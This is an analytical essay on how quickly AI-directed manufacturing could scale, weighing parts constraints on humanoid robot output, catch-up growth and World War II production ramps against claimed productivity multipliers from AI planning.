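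The second estimate starts from factories and parts. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The American aircraft industry employed about 2.1 million people at the end of 1943, so finding workers for final assembly should not be the main difficulty. Parts are harder to get. The table shows how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could supply if all of it went to humanoids.

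| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders (which measure a joint's position) | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Cameras, bearings, wiring and batteries are so plentiful that robots could use far more of them without straining supply. Precision reducers are the tightest constraint. Suppliers' existing plans would roughly quadruple reducer output by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold expansion plausible in a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million. They conclude that 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible by the end of 2030, and think more than 15 million would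 take unusually good luck.

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the first year. Construction takes time, so manufacturers would spend much of 2028 preparing to make robots. If output follows its old trend in 2028 and speeds up only in 2029 and 2030, the method based on precedents gives about 6 to 15 million humanoids a year, almost exactly what the reducer supply allows.

That adjustment may count the same delay twice. Wartime manufacturers also had to build plants, so their growth rates already include some of that delay. But wartime car companies started with enormous factories and workforces, while most humanoid makers are small. Subtracting a year seems reasonable, but the close agreement between the two estimates is partly luck.

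The estimate based on counting parts also has a weak step, which is the assumed expansion of reducer supply. Denain and Rivière support this assumption by comparing reducers with solar panels and car batteries, industries in which Chinese firms accepted thin margins and expanded aggressively. This estimate therefore also relies on precedents, but for a part instead of a whole robot. Even if reducer supply expanded enough, other parts would run short. At 10 million humanoids a year, the supply of torque sensors and encoders would have to grow eightfold, although Denain and Rivière suspect that public data understate current production of both.

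The number of robots could depend as much on their design as on the supply of reducers. The estimate of 5 to 15 million robots assumes a fairly simple humanoid. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorized joints) in each hand, and if most manufacturers copied that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers. The same supply would then be enough for only 1.7 to 5 million robots. Robots can probably do warehouse work with simple grippers, but much of construction and repair work would be harder without good hands.

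### Ten to twenty years from a working prototype

In his debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee uses a different kind of precedent, Starship's sidewalk robots. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see them deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee could not name any technical breakthrough they lacked. He suspects that a mixture of repairs, the need for human help and thin profits has slowed their spread.

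Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working humanoid to mass use implies rapid growth, though slower than in *AI 2027*. If manufacturers built 10,000 robots in the first year, reaching 100 million in 10 to 20 years would mean doubling every 9 to 18 months. The fast end is close to the wartime fighter ramp and faster than Forethought's peacetime examples of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Todd's 17-year path without car factories falls within Lee's range.

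Lee disagrees with the faster forecasters mainly about when the ramp can start. He thinks today's humanoids are far from having human-like hands or durability. Cotra suspects that their main weakness is software, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make existing designs useful almost immediately, and manufacturers are already building them in the thousands. Shulman similarly said in 2023 that robot hands were expensive partly because nobody had the software to use them, so nobody made them in large numbers.

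Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once production is growing, but he worries about reliability, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth buying. Durability also affects how many robots a given rate of production can sustain. If robots last three years, as Todd assumes, making 100 million a year can sustain a workforce of 300 million, but if they last a week, it can sustain only about 2 million. Three years is a demanding assumption because Todd also assumes the robots work around the clock. For comparison, a car driven 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles.

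The main forecasts in the debate are about when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning able to keep expanding with no human labor. Cotra puts better-than-even odds on this happening within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of about 50 years. Self-sufficiency requires robots to do the last awkward 1% of each job, such as crawling under a building to connect a cable. A robot industry could become enormous long before then, and Lee expects most of the growth to come from specialized machines with human helpers.

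Lee and Cotra each named evidence that would change their minds. Lee would consider himself wrong if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if their hands were poor, while Cotra wants to see measured progress in robotic hands. The number of humanoids is already doubling every six months. This seems to count against Lee, but it is weak evidence that humanoids are useful, because Denain and Rivière report that most buyers want them for research or marketing.

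The economist Matt Clancy is similarly cautious because of bottlenecks, but his argument is about whole economies, where a few slow sectors can greatly limit overall growth. It is weaker against a forecast for a single product, whose production can grow by taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy.

### Where the multipliers come from

All of these forecasts depend heavily on the multiplier chosen for AI direction. Todd's path without car factories takes either eight years or 20 months depending on the multiplier, and no experiment or historical record shows which is closer.

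Todd gives two reasons to expect some increase. Advanced AI could help manage factory construction, and the first robots could build more factories day and night. Neither reason implies a particular number. The second also concerns robot labor rather than planning, so a forecaster who multiplied by ten for AI management and then added robot workers separately would count the gain from robot labor twice. *AI 2027* likewise presents its fivefold figure as a judgment, without deriving it.

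The closest thing to a measurement in the scenario is a remark by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the usual time. *AI 2027* treats the remark with heavy skepticism. Even if it is accurate, it compares one exceptional human project with ordinary ones. The wartime ramps were already exceptional, with talented managers and urgent deadlines, so forecasters can't simply apply a tenfold gain over normal practice on top of them.

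A large multiplier also requires nearly every step to speed up. If a fifth of the time in a ramp goes to steps that better management cannot shorten, the whole ramp can be at most five times faster. For a tenfold gain, that share can be at most a tenth. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, which is close to the fastest that Denain and Rivière expect. A fivefold speedup would cut that to about seven weeks, and a tenfold speedup to less than four. Perhaps AI could achieve this by redesigning the factory, or by doing without a new building, as some drone makers in Ukraine did. But none of the forecasts lays out such a schedule.

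"Five times faster" can mean two very different things. Wartime fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying that rate by five gives 14-fold growth a year, while dividing the doubling time by five gives 2.8⁵, or about 172-fold. *AI 2027* applies the figure to the time it takes to convert existing factories. That is a narrower claim than either, because a car plant can be converted into a robot plant only once.

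## Is catch-up growth or growth at the frontier the fairer comparison?

China's economy has grown by as much as 15% in a year, while the richest economies have grown by around 2% a year for more than a century. China was mostly adopting technologies and designs that already existed elsewhere, which economists call catch-up growth. A country that already uses the most advanced methods can expand only with new designs or with more workers and capital. AI-directed factories could resemble either case. Erdil and Besiroglu use China's record as a precedent for how quickly an economy can add machinery, and note that 30% annual growth would only require doubling China's best rate.

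### Why catching up is fast

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the classic explanation of rapid catch-up growth in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). A country that industrializes late has a backlog of technology to borrow, and the larger the backlog, the faster its manufacturing can grow once industrialization begins. It can buy machines it cannot yet design, hire foreign managers and engineers, and skip designs that failed elsewhere. It still has to pay for large modern plants. In Gerschenkron's account, investment banks financed them in Germany and the state financed them in Russia.

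Much of this knowledge travels with people and equipment. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that smugglers moved workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and that the government eventually gave up.

South Korea's steelworks at Pohang is a good modern example of catch-up growth. The company that built it had never made steel before. Japanese steelmakers supplied plans and equipment and trained Korean engineers in their own mills. Construction began in 1970, and the works opened in 1973 with a capacity of about a million tons a year. By 1983 it could make about nine million tons a year. Capacity had grown roughly 24% a year, doubling about every three years.

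Moving workers from farms to factories adds to growth even if neither becomes more productive. Suppose 80% of workers farm, and a factory worker produces four times as much as a farmer. Moving a tenth of the workforce from farms into factories raises total output by 19%. The gain runs out when few farmers are left to move.

But most poor countries do not catch up this quickly. In the early 1990s, the economists Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that poorer economies typically close only about 2% of the remaining gap each year, even after adjusting for differences in schooling, investment and other factors. At that rate, closing half the gap takes 35 years. Dani Rodrik later found that manufacturing productivity converges even without those adjustments, so factory methods seem to spread between countries more easily than most. Even so, a forecast that starts from the 10% growth of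 Japan, South Korea or China is based on unusually successful countries.

### Why growth at the frontier is slow

In standard growth theory, a country that has caught up can't keep growing quickly by adding machines alone. A common formula for output, which Erdil and Besiroglu also use, is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L is labor, K is capital (machines and buildings) and A is the level of technology. Doubling capital while labor stays fixed multiplies output by 2^0.3, or 1.23. The next doubling takes twice as much new machinery and adds only another 23%. Eventually, most investment goes to replacing what wears out, and lasting growth in output per worker has to come from A, which means new ideas.

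Ideas also seem to be getting harder to find, as Nicholas Bloom and colleagues concluded in a 2020 paper. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell described their result as showing that research effort has had to grow three times as fast as productivity over the last century.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the ratio from a model in which the level of technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to I^λ / A^φ. Here I is research effort, and φ measures how much harder each advance makes the next one. For growth to stay steady, I^λ / A^φ has to stay constant, so A must grow λ/φ times as fast as I. They take λ/φ to be about 0.32 for the United States, based on Bloom's paper, so 3% annual growth in research effort yields about 1% annual growth in productivity. Technology will therefore advance slowly in a country whose research workforce grows slowly.

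Trammell also described a dissenting argument by James Bessen and a co-author that ideas have not become harder to find. They say new research increasingly takes business from earlier research. A company might spend billions on logistics to win customers from a rival, with little gain in total output. Trammell is unsure whether this is entirely right. If it is, economy-wide figures exaggerate how hard it is to improve a factory.

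### Would AI-designed factories have anything to copy?

Catch-up rates could overstate AI-directed growth for two reasons. A factory designed by AI and run by robots would have no older version abroad to copy, so its designers would have to make the early mistakes themselves. They also couldn't buy the machines from a more advanced country. Pohang expanded so fast partly because Japan already had an industry that made steelworks equipment. If the whole world expanded at once, the extra machine tools would have to be built first.

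Binder argues that an economy at the frontier could grow fast without new ideas if factories can make robot workers. He says the standard prediction applies to an economy that cannot manufacture its workforce. With robot workers, labor (L in the formula) grows along with capital (K), and doubling both doubles output even if technology (A) never changes. The economy could expand by building more of the steel mills and motor plants it already has. The first doublings would then resemble catch-up growth, even with no leading economy to copy, because the designs already exist and only the workers and machines are missing.

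The American war economy gives this argument some support. Industrial output more than doubled between 1939 and 1944. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, mainly because manufacturers switched from goods they knew well to goods they had rarely made. An economy at the frontier therefore grew very quickly, despite becoming less efficient, by putting more people and idle plants to work, and robots would let such an economy keep adding workers.

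Designers could also copy factories that are better than today's average. *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster*, a technical post on LessWrong, examines how much faster an automated economy could grow with methods already in use somewhere. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. The post assumes AI could close about a third of the spread between plants, since the rest reflects location, pricing and measurement error.

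Old factories could also be useful models. A 1947 steel mill used more workers and less machinery per ton of steel than a 2017 mill, which would be an advantage if robots made labor cheap. But only 97 of 398 American industries make products similar enough to those in older records to be compared, and the 1947 economy had no way to make robots or modern computers.

Binder's reply is more convincing about designs than about machines. He accepts that machine tools would be scarce at first and expects the economy's total output to take several years to double. China's output doubled in about seven years when it was growing at 10% a year, so even if Binder is right, the first doubling might not be much faster than the best catch-up growth.

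Copying also raises living standards less than it raises physical output. Trammell imagines an economy whose only product is horses. People would rather have ten horses than five, but no number of horses would make them as well off as a middle-class American today. This matters much more for forecasts of prosperity than for forecasts of how many power plants, weapons or robots the world could build.

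### Synthetic rubber was only partly new

The United States built its synthetic rubber industry in four years, but much of the technology came from Germany. The industry was therefore partly copied, even though it looks like the best historical case of fast growth with nothing to copy.

*Synthetic Rubber* (Solo 1959), a study for a US Senate subcommittee, describes how Standard Oil of New Jersey obtained the technology for Buna S, a tire rubber made from butadiene and styrene. Standard shared patents with the German chemical company IG Farben, which had developed the rubber. In 1938 and 1939, German experts brought test data, mixing techniques and finished tires to American manufacturers. A September 1939 agreement gave Standard full American rights to the joint patents. In 1942, the four largest rubber companies agreed to share patents and standardize their factory plans, according to American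 Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program*, so later plants could copy earlier ones.

Making butadiene from oil was the new part. The Soviet Union already made synthetic rubber from alcohol, but American planners built their program around an oil-based process. Field writes that nobody had tested this process at scale. The planners added alcohol plants later. The table combines his account with figures from American Affairs.

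| | Alcohol-based butadiene | Oil-based butadiene |
|---|---|---|
| Start of production | All three large plants in 1943 | Three largest plants in 1944 |
| Output compared with rated capacity | Far above | Consistently below |
| Share of planned capacity, 1943 | About 33% | About 67% |
| Share of actual supply, 1943 | 83% | About 17% |
| Cost per pound, 1945 | 41 cents | 10.5 cents |

In 1943, the alcohol plants delivered about ten times as much butadiene per ton of planned capacity as the oil-based plants. This was partly because the oil process was untested, but alcohol plants were also simpler to build and needed fewer scarce materials, and some of the oil plants relied on a refinery by-product that was also needed for aviation fuel. The oil process was a poor choice for a fast ramp but a good long-term investment, since by 1945 oil-based butadiene cost about a quarter as much as butadiene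 made from alcohol.

The four-year figure overstates how long the engineering took, because more than a year of it was political delay. Planners had settled the basic design by November 1940, but Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, cancelled the program the following February. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, construction had not started on any butadiene plant. Rubber production caught up with wartime demand in the second quarter of 1944, about two and a half years after the attack. Standard's Frank Howard had predicted 24 to 30 months, while Jones's agency had expected 18.

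The growth rate is even less certain. American Affairs gives output of 230 tons in 1941 and over a million in 1945, or eightfold growth a year. It also puts synthetic rubber at under 1% of American consumption in 1941, which on Field's figures could be as much as 7,800 tons. If output started at 7,800 tons, it would have grown only 3.4-fold a year. Denain and Rivière's figure of 4.65-fold a year is between these two rates. For the main tire rubber alone, ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) gives about 3,300 tons by mid-1942 and 756,000 by 1945, roughly a 230-fold increase.

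A new product can also slow production in its customers' factories, even when its own plants run well. Making enough synthetic rubber did not end the shortage. Tire makers had to blend it with natural rubber, and the blends needed up to a third more labor in the final stage of production. From January to August 1944, milling capacity limited how much rubber of any kind they could turn into finished goods.

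### Wartime aircraft had a head start

American aircraft makers worked at the technological frontier, but they mostly built existing designs in larger numbers. All the aircraft that the Army Air Forces fought with were in production or under development before Pearl Harbor, according to "AAF Aircraft of World War II", a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. A new aircraft rarely took less than three years to go from conception to combat, and often took five or more, despite intensive efforts to shorten the time.

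The A-26 bomber started too late to contribute much to the ramp. Douglas began designing it in January 1941, using the best features of two earlier aircraft. It first flew in July 1942 and went into production in September 1943, but the Army had accepted only 21 by March 1944. Planners had hoped since 1942 that it would replace every other medium bomber. By the end of the war, the Army had accepted almost 2,500 A-26s, compared with 9,816 of the older B-25, whose design dated from 1938.

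The Army ordered the B-26 bomber in September 1939 without a prototype, which saved time but caused problems later. Production began about 17 months after the order, and a series of accidents followed, some of them fatal. In the spring of 1942, production stopped while engineers enlarged the wing and made other changes. The Army considered abandoning the aircraft twice more that year.

Borrowing a proven design was quicker than developing a new one. In 1940, the Air Corps arranged for the American car company Packard to make Britain's Merlin aircraft engine, and Packard was producing it the next year. Even this copy took some engineering, because Packard first had to redraw the engine to suit American production methods.

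Established designs also kept changing. *The Production Record* reports that manufacturers asked the government to freeze them so that assembly lines could run steadily, but the different theaters of war kept requiring alterations. The R-1830, a widely used engine, went through 24 models, none of them completely interchangeable with another.

The fighter rate of 2.8-fold a year therefore applies to a product that already has a workable design. A forecaster who uses it for a new product has to add development time separately.

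### Which AI-era products have settled designs?

Catch-up growth is the fairer comparison for cars, electric motors, solar panels and power plants, because they all have proven designs, experienced manufacturers and existing factories to copy. Tesla was already making the same car in California when it built its Shanghai plant in eight months. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles, according to Denain and Rivière. The comparison should allow for the extra machine tools that a worldwide expansion would need. Power plants belong toward the slow end of catch-up growth because they require so much capital. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double even after AI can do all human cognitive work, and another two years to double again.

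Some robots and parts have reached this stage too. Chinese makers of four-legged robots have undercut Boston Dynamics, the American company that pioneered them, by more than 90%, and now sell basic models for about $1,600. Chinese firms are also undercutting the established Japanese makers of precision reducers. Both are ordinary catch-up growth, because the Chinese firms have a leader to learn from.

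Dexterous general-purpose robots have no such settled design. Manufacturers still disagree about how complex the hands should be. Fingers need much smaller reducers than other joints, so a decision about hands could create demand that current suppliers are not equipped to meet. A company that built huge factories now might have to rebuild them, much as the B-26's makers had to stop and change the wing. These robots are better compared to a new wartime aircraft or oil-based butadiene. A forecast should allow several years for development before applying any production multiplier, unless there is good evidence that AI can shorten that time.

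But the first robots in an industrial boom may not need such hands. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple split hooks. He expects a capable AI to do a great deal with basic hardware, especially in factories redesigned for machines. Denain and Rivière note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision work with simple grippers. If arms and wheeled machines can do most factory work, many of the early robots would use known designs, and catch-up growth would be a fair comparison for them too. Dexterous humanoids could follow, for jobs in buildings not redesigned for robots.

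## Could abundant AI planning remove the coordination delays that slowed past ramps?

In the summer of 1942, American factories with workers, machines and urgent orders stood idle because they could not get steel or parts. Better planning might have prevented some of this, and AI could supply far more planning than any wartime government had. The time saved would depend on how much of the delay came from bad coordination rather than from work that takes months however well people plan it.

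### More priorities than steel

The United States first tried to steer scarce materials to military work with priority ratings, which determined the orders manufacturers should fill first. The ratings ran from A to C, with ten grades of each. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the ratings lost their meaning because officials tended to give everything an A-1, so that nobody could blame them if a project ran late. Contractors, who could rate their own orders to suppliers, did the same. In November 1941, the government split A-1 into ten new grades, and later added higher ones, up to AAA.

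Government agencies then signed over $100 billion of contracts in the first six months of 1942, more than the whole economy had ever produced in a year, according to *Defensive War*, part of an official 1946 history of the war agencies. In June, manufacturers sent in as many as 130,000 applications for ratings a week. The ratings became "hunting licenses" because they had no expiry date and little connection to the amount of material available.

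Programs took materials from one another. Rubber plants took valves that escort ships needed, and pipelines took steel from ships and railroads. Locomotive works switched to tanks when the country needed locomotives more. *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the same history, reports that scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines closed briefly that summer and fall. Meanwhile, some shipyards held steel they could not use for another 18 months.

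Time magazine reported that the Maritime Commission had canceled a contract for 200 Liberty cargo ships because of the steel shortage, abandoning $10 million of preliminary work on a shipyard in New Orleans. Officials had issued priorities for 85 million tons of steel over the previous year and had little idea where much of it had gone.

But better planning could not have delivered everything the agencies wanted. Their programs for 1942 added up to about $60 billion, while government economists thought at most about $40 billion was feasible. Industry produced about 10% more than that, despite the chaos. Most of the shortfall therefore came from impossible targets. But the economists' estimate was too low, so we can't use it to tell how much more a well-coordinated economy would have made.

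### The Controlled Materials Plan

The War Production Board, which President Roosevelt created in January 1942 to direct industrial mobilization, first tried to collect the missing information itself. Under its Production Requirements Plan, each manufacturer reported its orders, stocks and needs to Washington, where officials decided how much of each material the manufacturer could buy. The Board had too few staff to run this system well.

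Its replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, rationed only steel, copper and aluminum. The Board announced it on November 2, 1942, began using it in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. It worked in four steps:

1. Subcontractors listed how much of each metal they needed to make one unit of their product. They passed these lists up to the main contractors, who added their own needs and reported to the agency that had ordered the goods.
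2. Each agency sent its total to the Board, which compared the requests with expected supply and divided up each metal for the coming quarter.
3. The agencies shared out their portions among their main contractors, who passed part of what they received down to suppliers.
4. Each portion carried an allotment number, which worked as a ration ticket when a manufacturer ordered metal from a mill.

The plan grew from seven agencies to fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* reports that the Board had to divide the three metals into categories, including 13 of carbon steel and 21 of aluminum.

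Unlike the old ratings, the tickets roughly matched the metal available. For the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel against an expected supply of 15.4 million. The Board allotted them 16.7 million, and they passed on 15.9 million to their contractors, only 3% more than the expected supply.

The plan was also less ambitious than the one it replaced. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call it a retreat from detailed planning, because it covered far fewer materials and left agencies and contractors to decide who got what.

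### Did the plan speed up production?

Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with much of America's wartime output. The most influential was Eliot Janeway, who pointed out in 1951 that munitions production had risen from just over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Gropman also judges that the plan worked well, although it took thousands of people and a lot of time to run.

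Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to matter much. Monthly munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Kuznets estimated that war output grew only 2.3% between the second and fourth quarters of 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested for sudden changes in growth, and found that growth in total munitions output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Ammunition was the only category whose growth sped up in between, and it did so in February 1943, before the plan took effect.

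The metals were no longer very scarce by then either. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminum production in October, and both then fell because orders declined. In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies allotted only 88% of the expected aluminum supply.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt that manufacturers changed their behavior as soon as the Board announced the plan, because few businesses trusted the Board by late 1942 and the prospect of rationing would have encouraged them to hoard. The plan might still have made production more efficient without raising output. In the Maritime Commission's shipyards, output per hour of labor rose about 12% between July 1943 and its peak later that year. The plan could have contributed at most that gain there, and long production runs probably account for most of it.

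The timing evidence is convincing about this particular plan, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of planning in general. The system became compulsory in July 1943, so its record can't show what it would have done in early 1942, before the production lines began to stop. Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that the early delay may simply have been the time needed to build factories, and that much of the coordination came from high profits. If so, even excellent planning could have removed less delay than the stories of 1942 suggest.

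### What AI planners could have fixed

Some of the wartime delays came from a shortage of planners. The Controlled Materials Plan took eight months to go from announcement to full operation, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that the files on it kept by Eberstadt, the official who designed it, were almost entirely about staffing problems. The War Production Board had already grown from 6,000 employees to 18,000 in the first half of 1942. AI systems could presumably do most of this office work once they had the data.

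The case for AI planning is strongest with parts, which the metal rations did not cover. A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait for valves or motors. If a supplier had more orders with the top priority rating than it could fill, it had to fill the earliest ones first. The Navy might then get electrical equipment for a ship that would not launch for another year, while the Army waited for equipment it needed urgently.

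In June 1943, the Board introduced a system to fix this. Contractors told their suppliers which ship or tank each part was for and when they needed it, and the suppliers told their own suppliers. The Board made the system compulsory in September but had to simplify it by February 1944 because, according to *Full Tide of War*, the paperwork and time it required had made it unworkable. Officials had a sensible method but lacked the capacity to run it. Software could track the same information for every part and update it daily.

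AI could also redesign products to use less of whatever is scarce. Time reported that government statisticians estimated the country could save 200,000 tons of steel a month by using less in barracks, warehouses and similar buildings. That would have been under 3% of national steel capacity, but a planner that could review thousands of designs at once might find many savings of this size.

Finding bottlenecks earlier would have helped less than one might expect. The Board's planning committee warned on March 17, 1942 that the war programs were too large. The Army had set its supply program for the year at $62 billion in February. It cut this to $45 billion in April and $38 billion in May, then raised it to $40 billion in September. It did not settle on $31 billion, about what industry produced, until November. The committee also warned three times between March and June that the government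 was building too many factories.

An AI system could have produced the first warning in January and updated it every morning, but the Army and Navy would still have had to accept less than they wanted. Better forecasts might have made the case for cuts harder to reject. But when agencies or companies compete for the same steel, somebody needs the authority to settle the dispute.

### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

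Forethought's tenfold estimate for AI direction multiplies three factors, 2 × 3 × 2, and rounds down from 12. All three look high.

The first factor of 2 comes from workers performing more like the best in their job. Forethought cites two studies of differences between workers in the same kind of job, which imply that a worker three standard deviations above average, better than about 99.9% of the others, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. Doubling output would therefore require raising the average worker above even that level. Raising the average by one standard deviation, still a large improvement, would multiply output by about 1.2 to 1.3. Some of the difference between workers also comes from strength, dexterity and long practice, which an earpiece cannot provide.

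The factor of 3 is for better-run firms. In the research Forethought cites, firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive, but this range includes the effect of better equipment.

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues measured the effect of better management more directly in an experiment reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants run by large Indian textile firms and compared them with plants that did not get the full program. The whole study covered only 17 firms, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. Productivity rose 17% in the first year. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, quality defects also fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and output rose 9.4%.

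Tripling productivity would take about seven successive gains of 17%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Forethought, since an AI manager could watch every machine all day and might find improvements that the consultants missed. But these plants probably had more room to improve than the well-run factories that would lead an industrial boom.

Advice alone was also less effective than advice with help carrying it out. Firms that received only a diagnosis of their problems typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings. An AI system that only recommends changes might meet the same resistance.

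One finding suggests that AI could have a large effect. Bloom and colleagues concluded that limits on managers' time seemed to stop well-run firms from expanding and driving out badly run ones. The plants that received help were better managed, and their owners opened more plants within three years. If AI made good managers abundant, the best firms could grow much faster, and that gain would be in addition to the 17%.

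The last factor of 2, for office workers who move into manual jobs, is Forethought's own judgment. Even if the number of manual workers doubled, they would have to share the existing machines until factories built more. If output is proportional to labor to the power of 0.7, as in the standard formula, doubling labor alone multiplies output by 1.62.

The table shows how much the total depends on these choices. Both sets of factors go into the same formula, which treats better workers as extra labor and better management as a gain in overall productivity. The lower case uses the textile result for management.

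| | Forethought's factors | Lower factors |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 1.25 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.17 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 2 |
| Simple product | 12 | 2.9 |
| Output with the same machines | 7.9 | 2.2 |

A 2.2-fold gain would still be enormous for an economy, but the wartime fighter program achieved as much in about nine months. The lower figure could easily be wrong too, because it rests on one experiment in one industry and on the assumption that AI can find nothing beyond what human consultants already recommend.

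### AI in today's factories

Companies have begun to use AI for some of this planning. The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026) describes digital twins, detailed computer simulations that let engineers test a product or a production line before building it. In 2025, the Japanese company Hitachi unveiled software that analyzes data from sensors and cameras across a factory and can change operations in response. Rockwell Automation, an American equipment maker, is piloting a largely self-directing factory at a small site in Singapore.

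The most impressive example is a Siemens plant in Amberg, Germany, which makes 1,500 types of machine controller. It produces around 20 times as much as when it opened in 1989, with about the same number of workers. Its output has therefore grown a little under 9% a year, doubling about every eight years. The gain reflects decades of robots, software and product changes, so only a small part can be due to recent AI.

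None of these examples compares output or construction time with and without AI planning. They show that manufacturers consider the tools worth trying, but they provide no basis for expecting a twofold improvement, let alone a tenfold one. The consultancy Roland Berger also forecast modest growth in sales of automation equipment, at 3–4% in 2026 and 6–7% a year for the rest of the decade.

A factory plan can fail on physical details. In the 1980s, General Motors set out to build a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, that would run without people. The robots couldn't tell car models apart, fit bumpers or paint properly, and the company eventually closed the plant. Simulation would catch more of these problems today, but until recently simulations often failed when the lighting or the shape of an object changed. The Economist reports only that larger AI models may help solve this.

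### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Much of what makes a factory work is tacit knowledge, which experienced staff use but have never put into words. In his debate with Cotra, Lee thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

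Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to automate this work, so they would already have trained AI systems on it. She also said that AI systems might become good enough learners to work out what they had not been taught, by reading the textbooks and experimenting efficiently.

Her first reply works best for plants already running, where AI can learn from the staff and watch the machines. It is weaker for a new process because nobody has the knowledge yet. The second could also apply to new processes, but each experiment takes as long as the machine needs to run, however fast the AI thinks. AI could need far fewer experiments than engineers do, and the speed of a restart would depend mostly on how many it needed.

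Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than what AI managers would face in an early ramp, when the Taiwanese engineers would still be there to answer questions. Tacit knowledge would then matter most when a company tries to build many plants at once, because experienced staff can't be at every site. Lee suspects that the difficulty of passing on this knowledge may be the main obstacle to making advanced chips in the United States. If AI could learn it once and supply it to every plant, it would remove a constraint that held back past ramps.

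### Missing and false figures

A planner also needs accurate figures, which wartime officials often lacked. In January 1943, an article from the U.S. Naval Institute reported that nobody had yet found a way to get the necessary facts about material requirements. Officials could use the agencies' estimates, producers' order books or reports from every company that used the material. *Defensive War* doubts that much better planning was possible at the time. Planners did not know how much material particular products used, and they would have had to predict the output of new plants using new methods on an unprecedented scale.

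AI could fix much of this. It could read engineering drawings to calculate how much steel a tank needs, then compare the answer with deliveries and photographs of the stockyard. The War Production Board would have needed far more people than it could hire to check every claim this way.

Deliberately false figures are a harder problem. Agencies asked for more metal than they needed because they expected the Board to cut their requests. The office that allocated aluminum for aircraft kept what one history of the program called a "double set of books". It overstated its needs, and when the Board gave it less than it asked for, it did not cut its production plans as the rules required. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, it took two quarters to bring reported needs into line with production. By then, aluminum output had already peaked.

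Companies would have similar reasons to mislead an AI planner. A supplier might hide spare capacity to keep prices high, or refuse to share production data that could help a rival. AI would make companies' claims easier to check, but it would also help them write convincing false ones. Some firms do share data on agreed terms. In September 2025, Siemens announced a deal with German machine makers to pool anonymized data for training industrial AI. A company would have less of this problem if it owned its whole supply chain or could pay suppliers enough to expand.

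### How much of a project is planning?

Even perfect planning can save only the time that planning takes. Suppose a new plant takes 24 months, with 9 months of planning and procurement followed by 15 months of construction and installation. Eliminating the first 9 months would make the project 24 / 15 = 1.6 times as fast.

The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

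where p is the share of the time that AI can shorten and s is how many times faster it makes that share. Here p is 9/24, or 0.375. The table gives the results for different values of s, and for a case in which better coordination also saves time on the building site.

| Change | Planning and procurement | Construction and installation | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 15 months | 24 months | 1.0 |
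| Planning 3 times faster | 3 months | 15 months | 18 months | 1.3 |
| Planning 10 times faster | 0.9 months | 15 months | 15.9 months | 1.5 |
| No planning time | None | 15 months | 15 months | 1.6 |
| No planning time, and 3 months less waiting on site | None | 12 months | 12 months | 2.0 |

Making planning instantaneous rather than ten times faster would save less than another month. The fivefold speedup in *AI 2027* would require finishing the whole plant in under five months, so AI would have to shorten construction by about two-thirds even if planning took no time.

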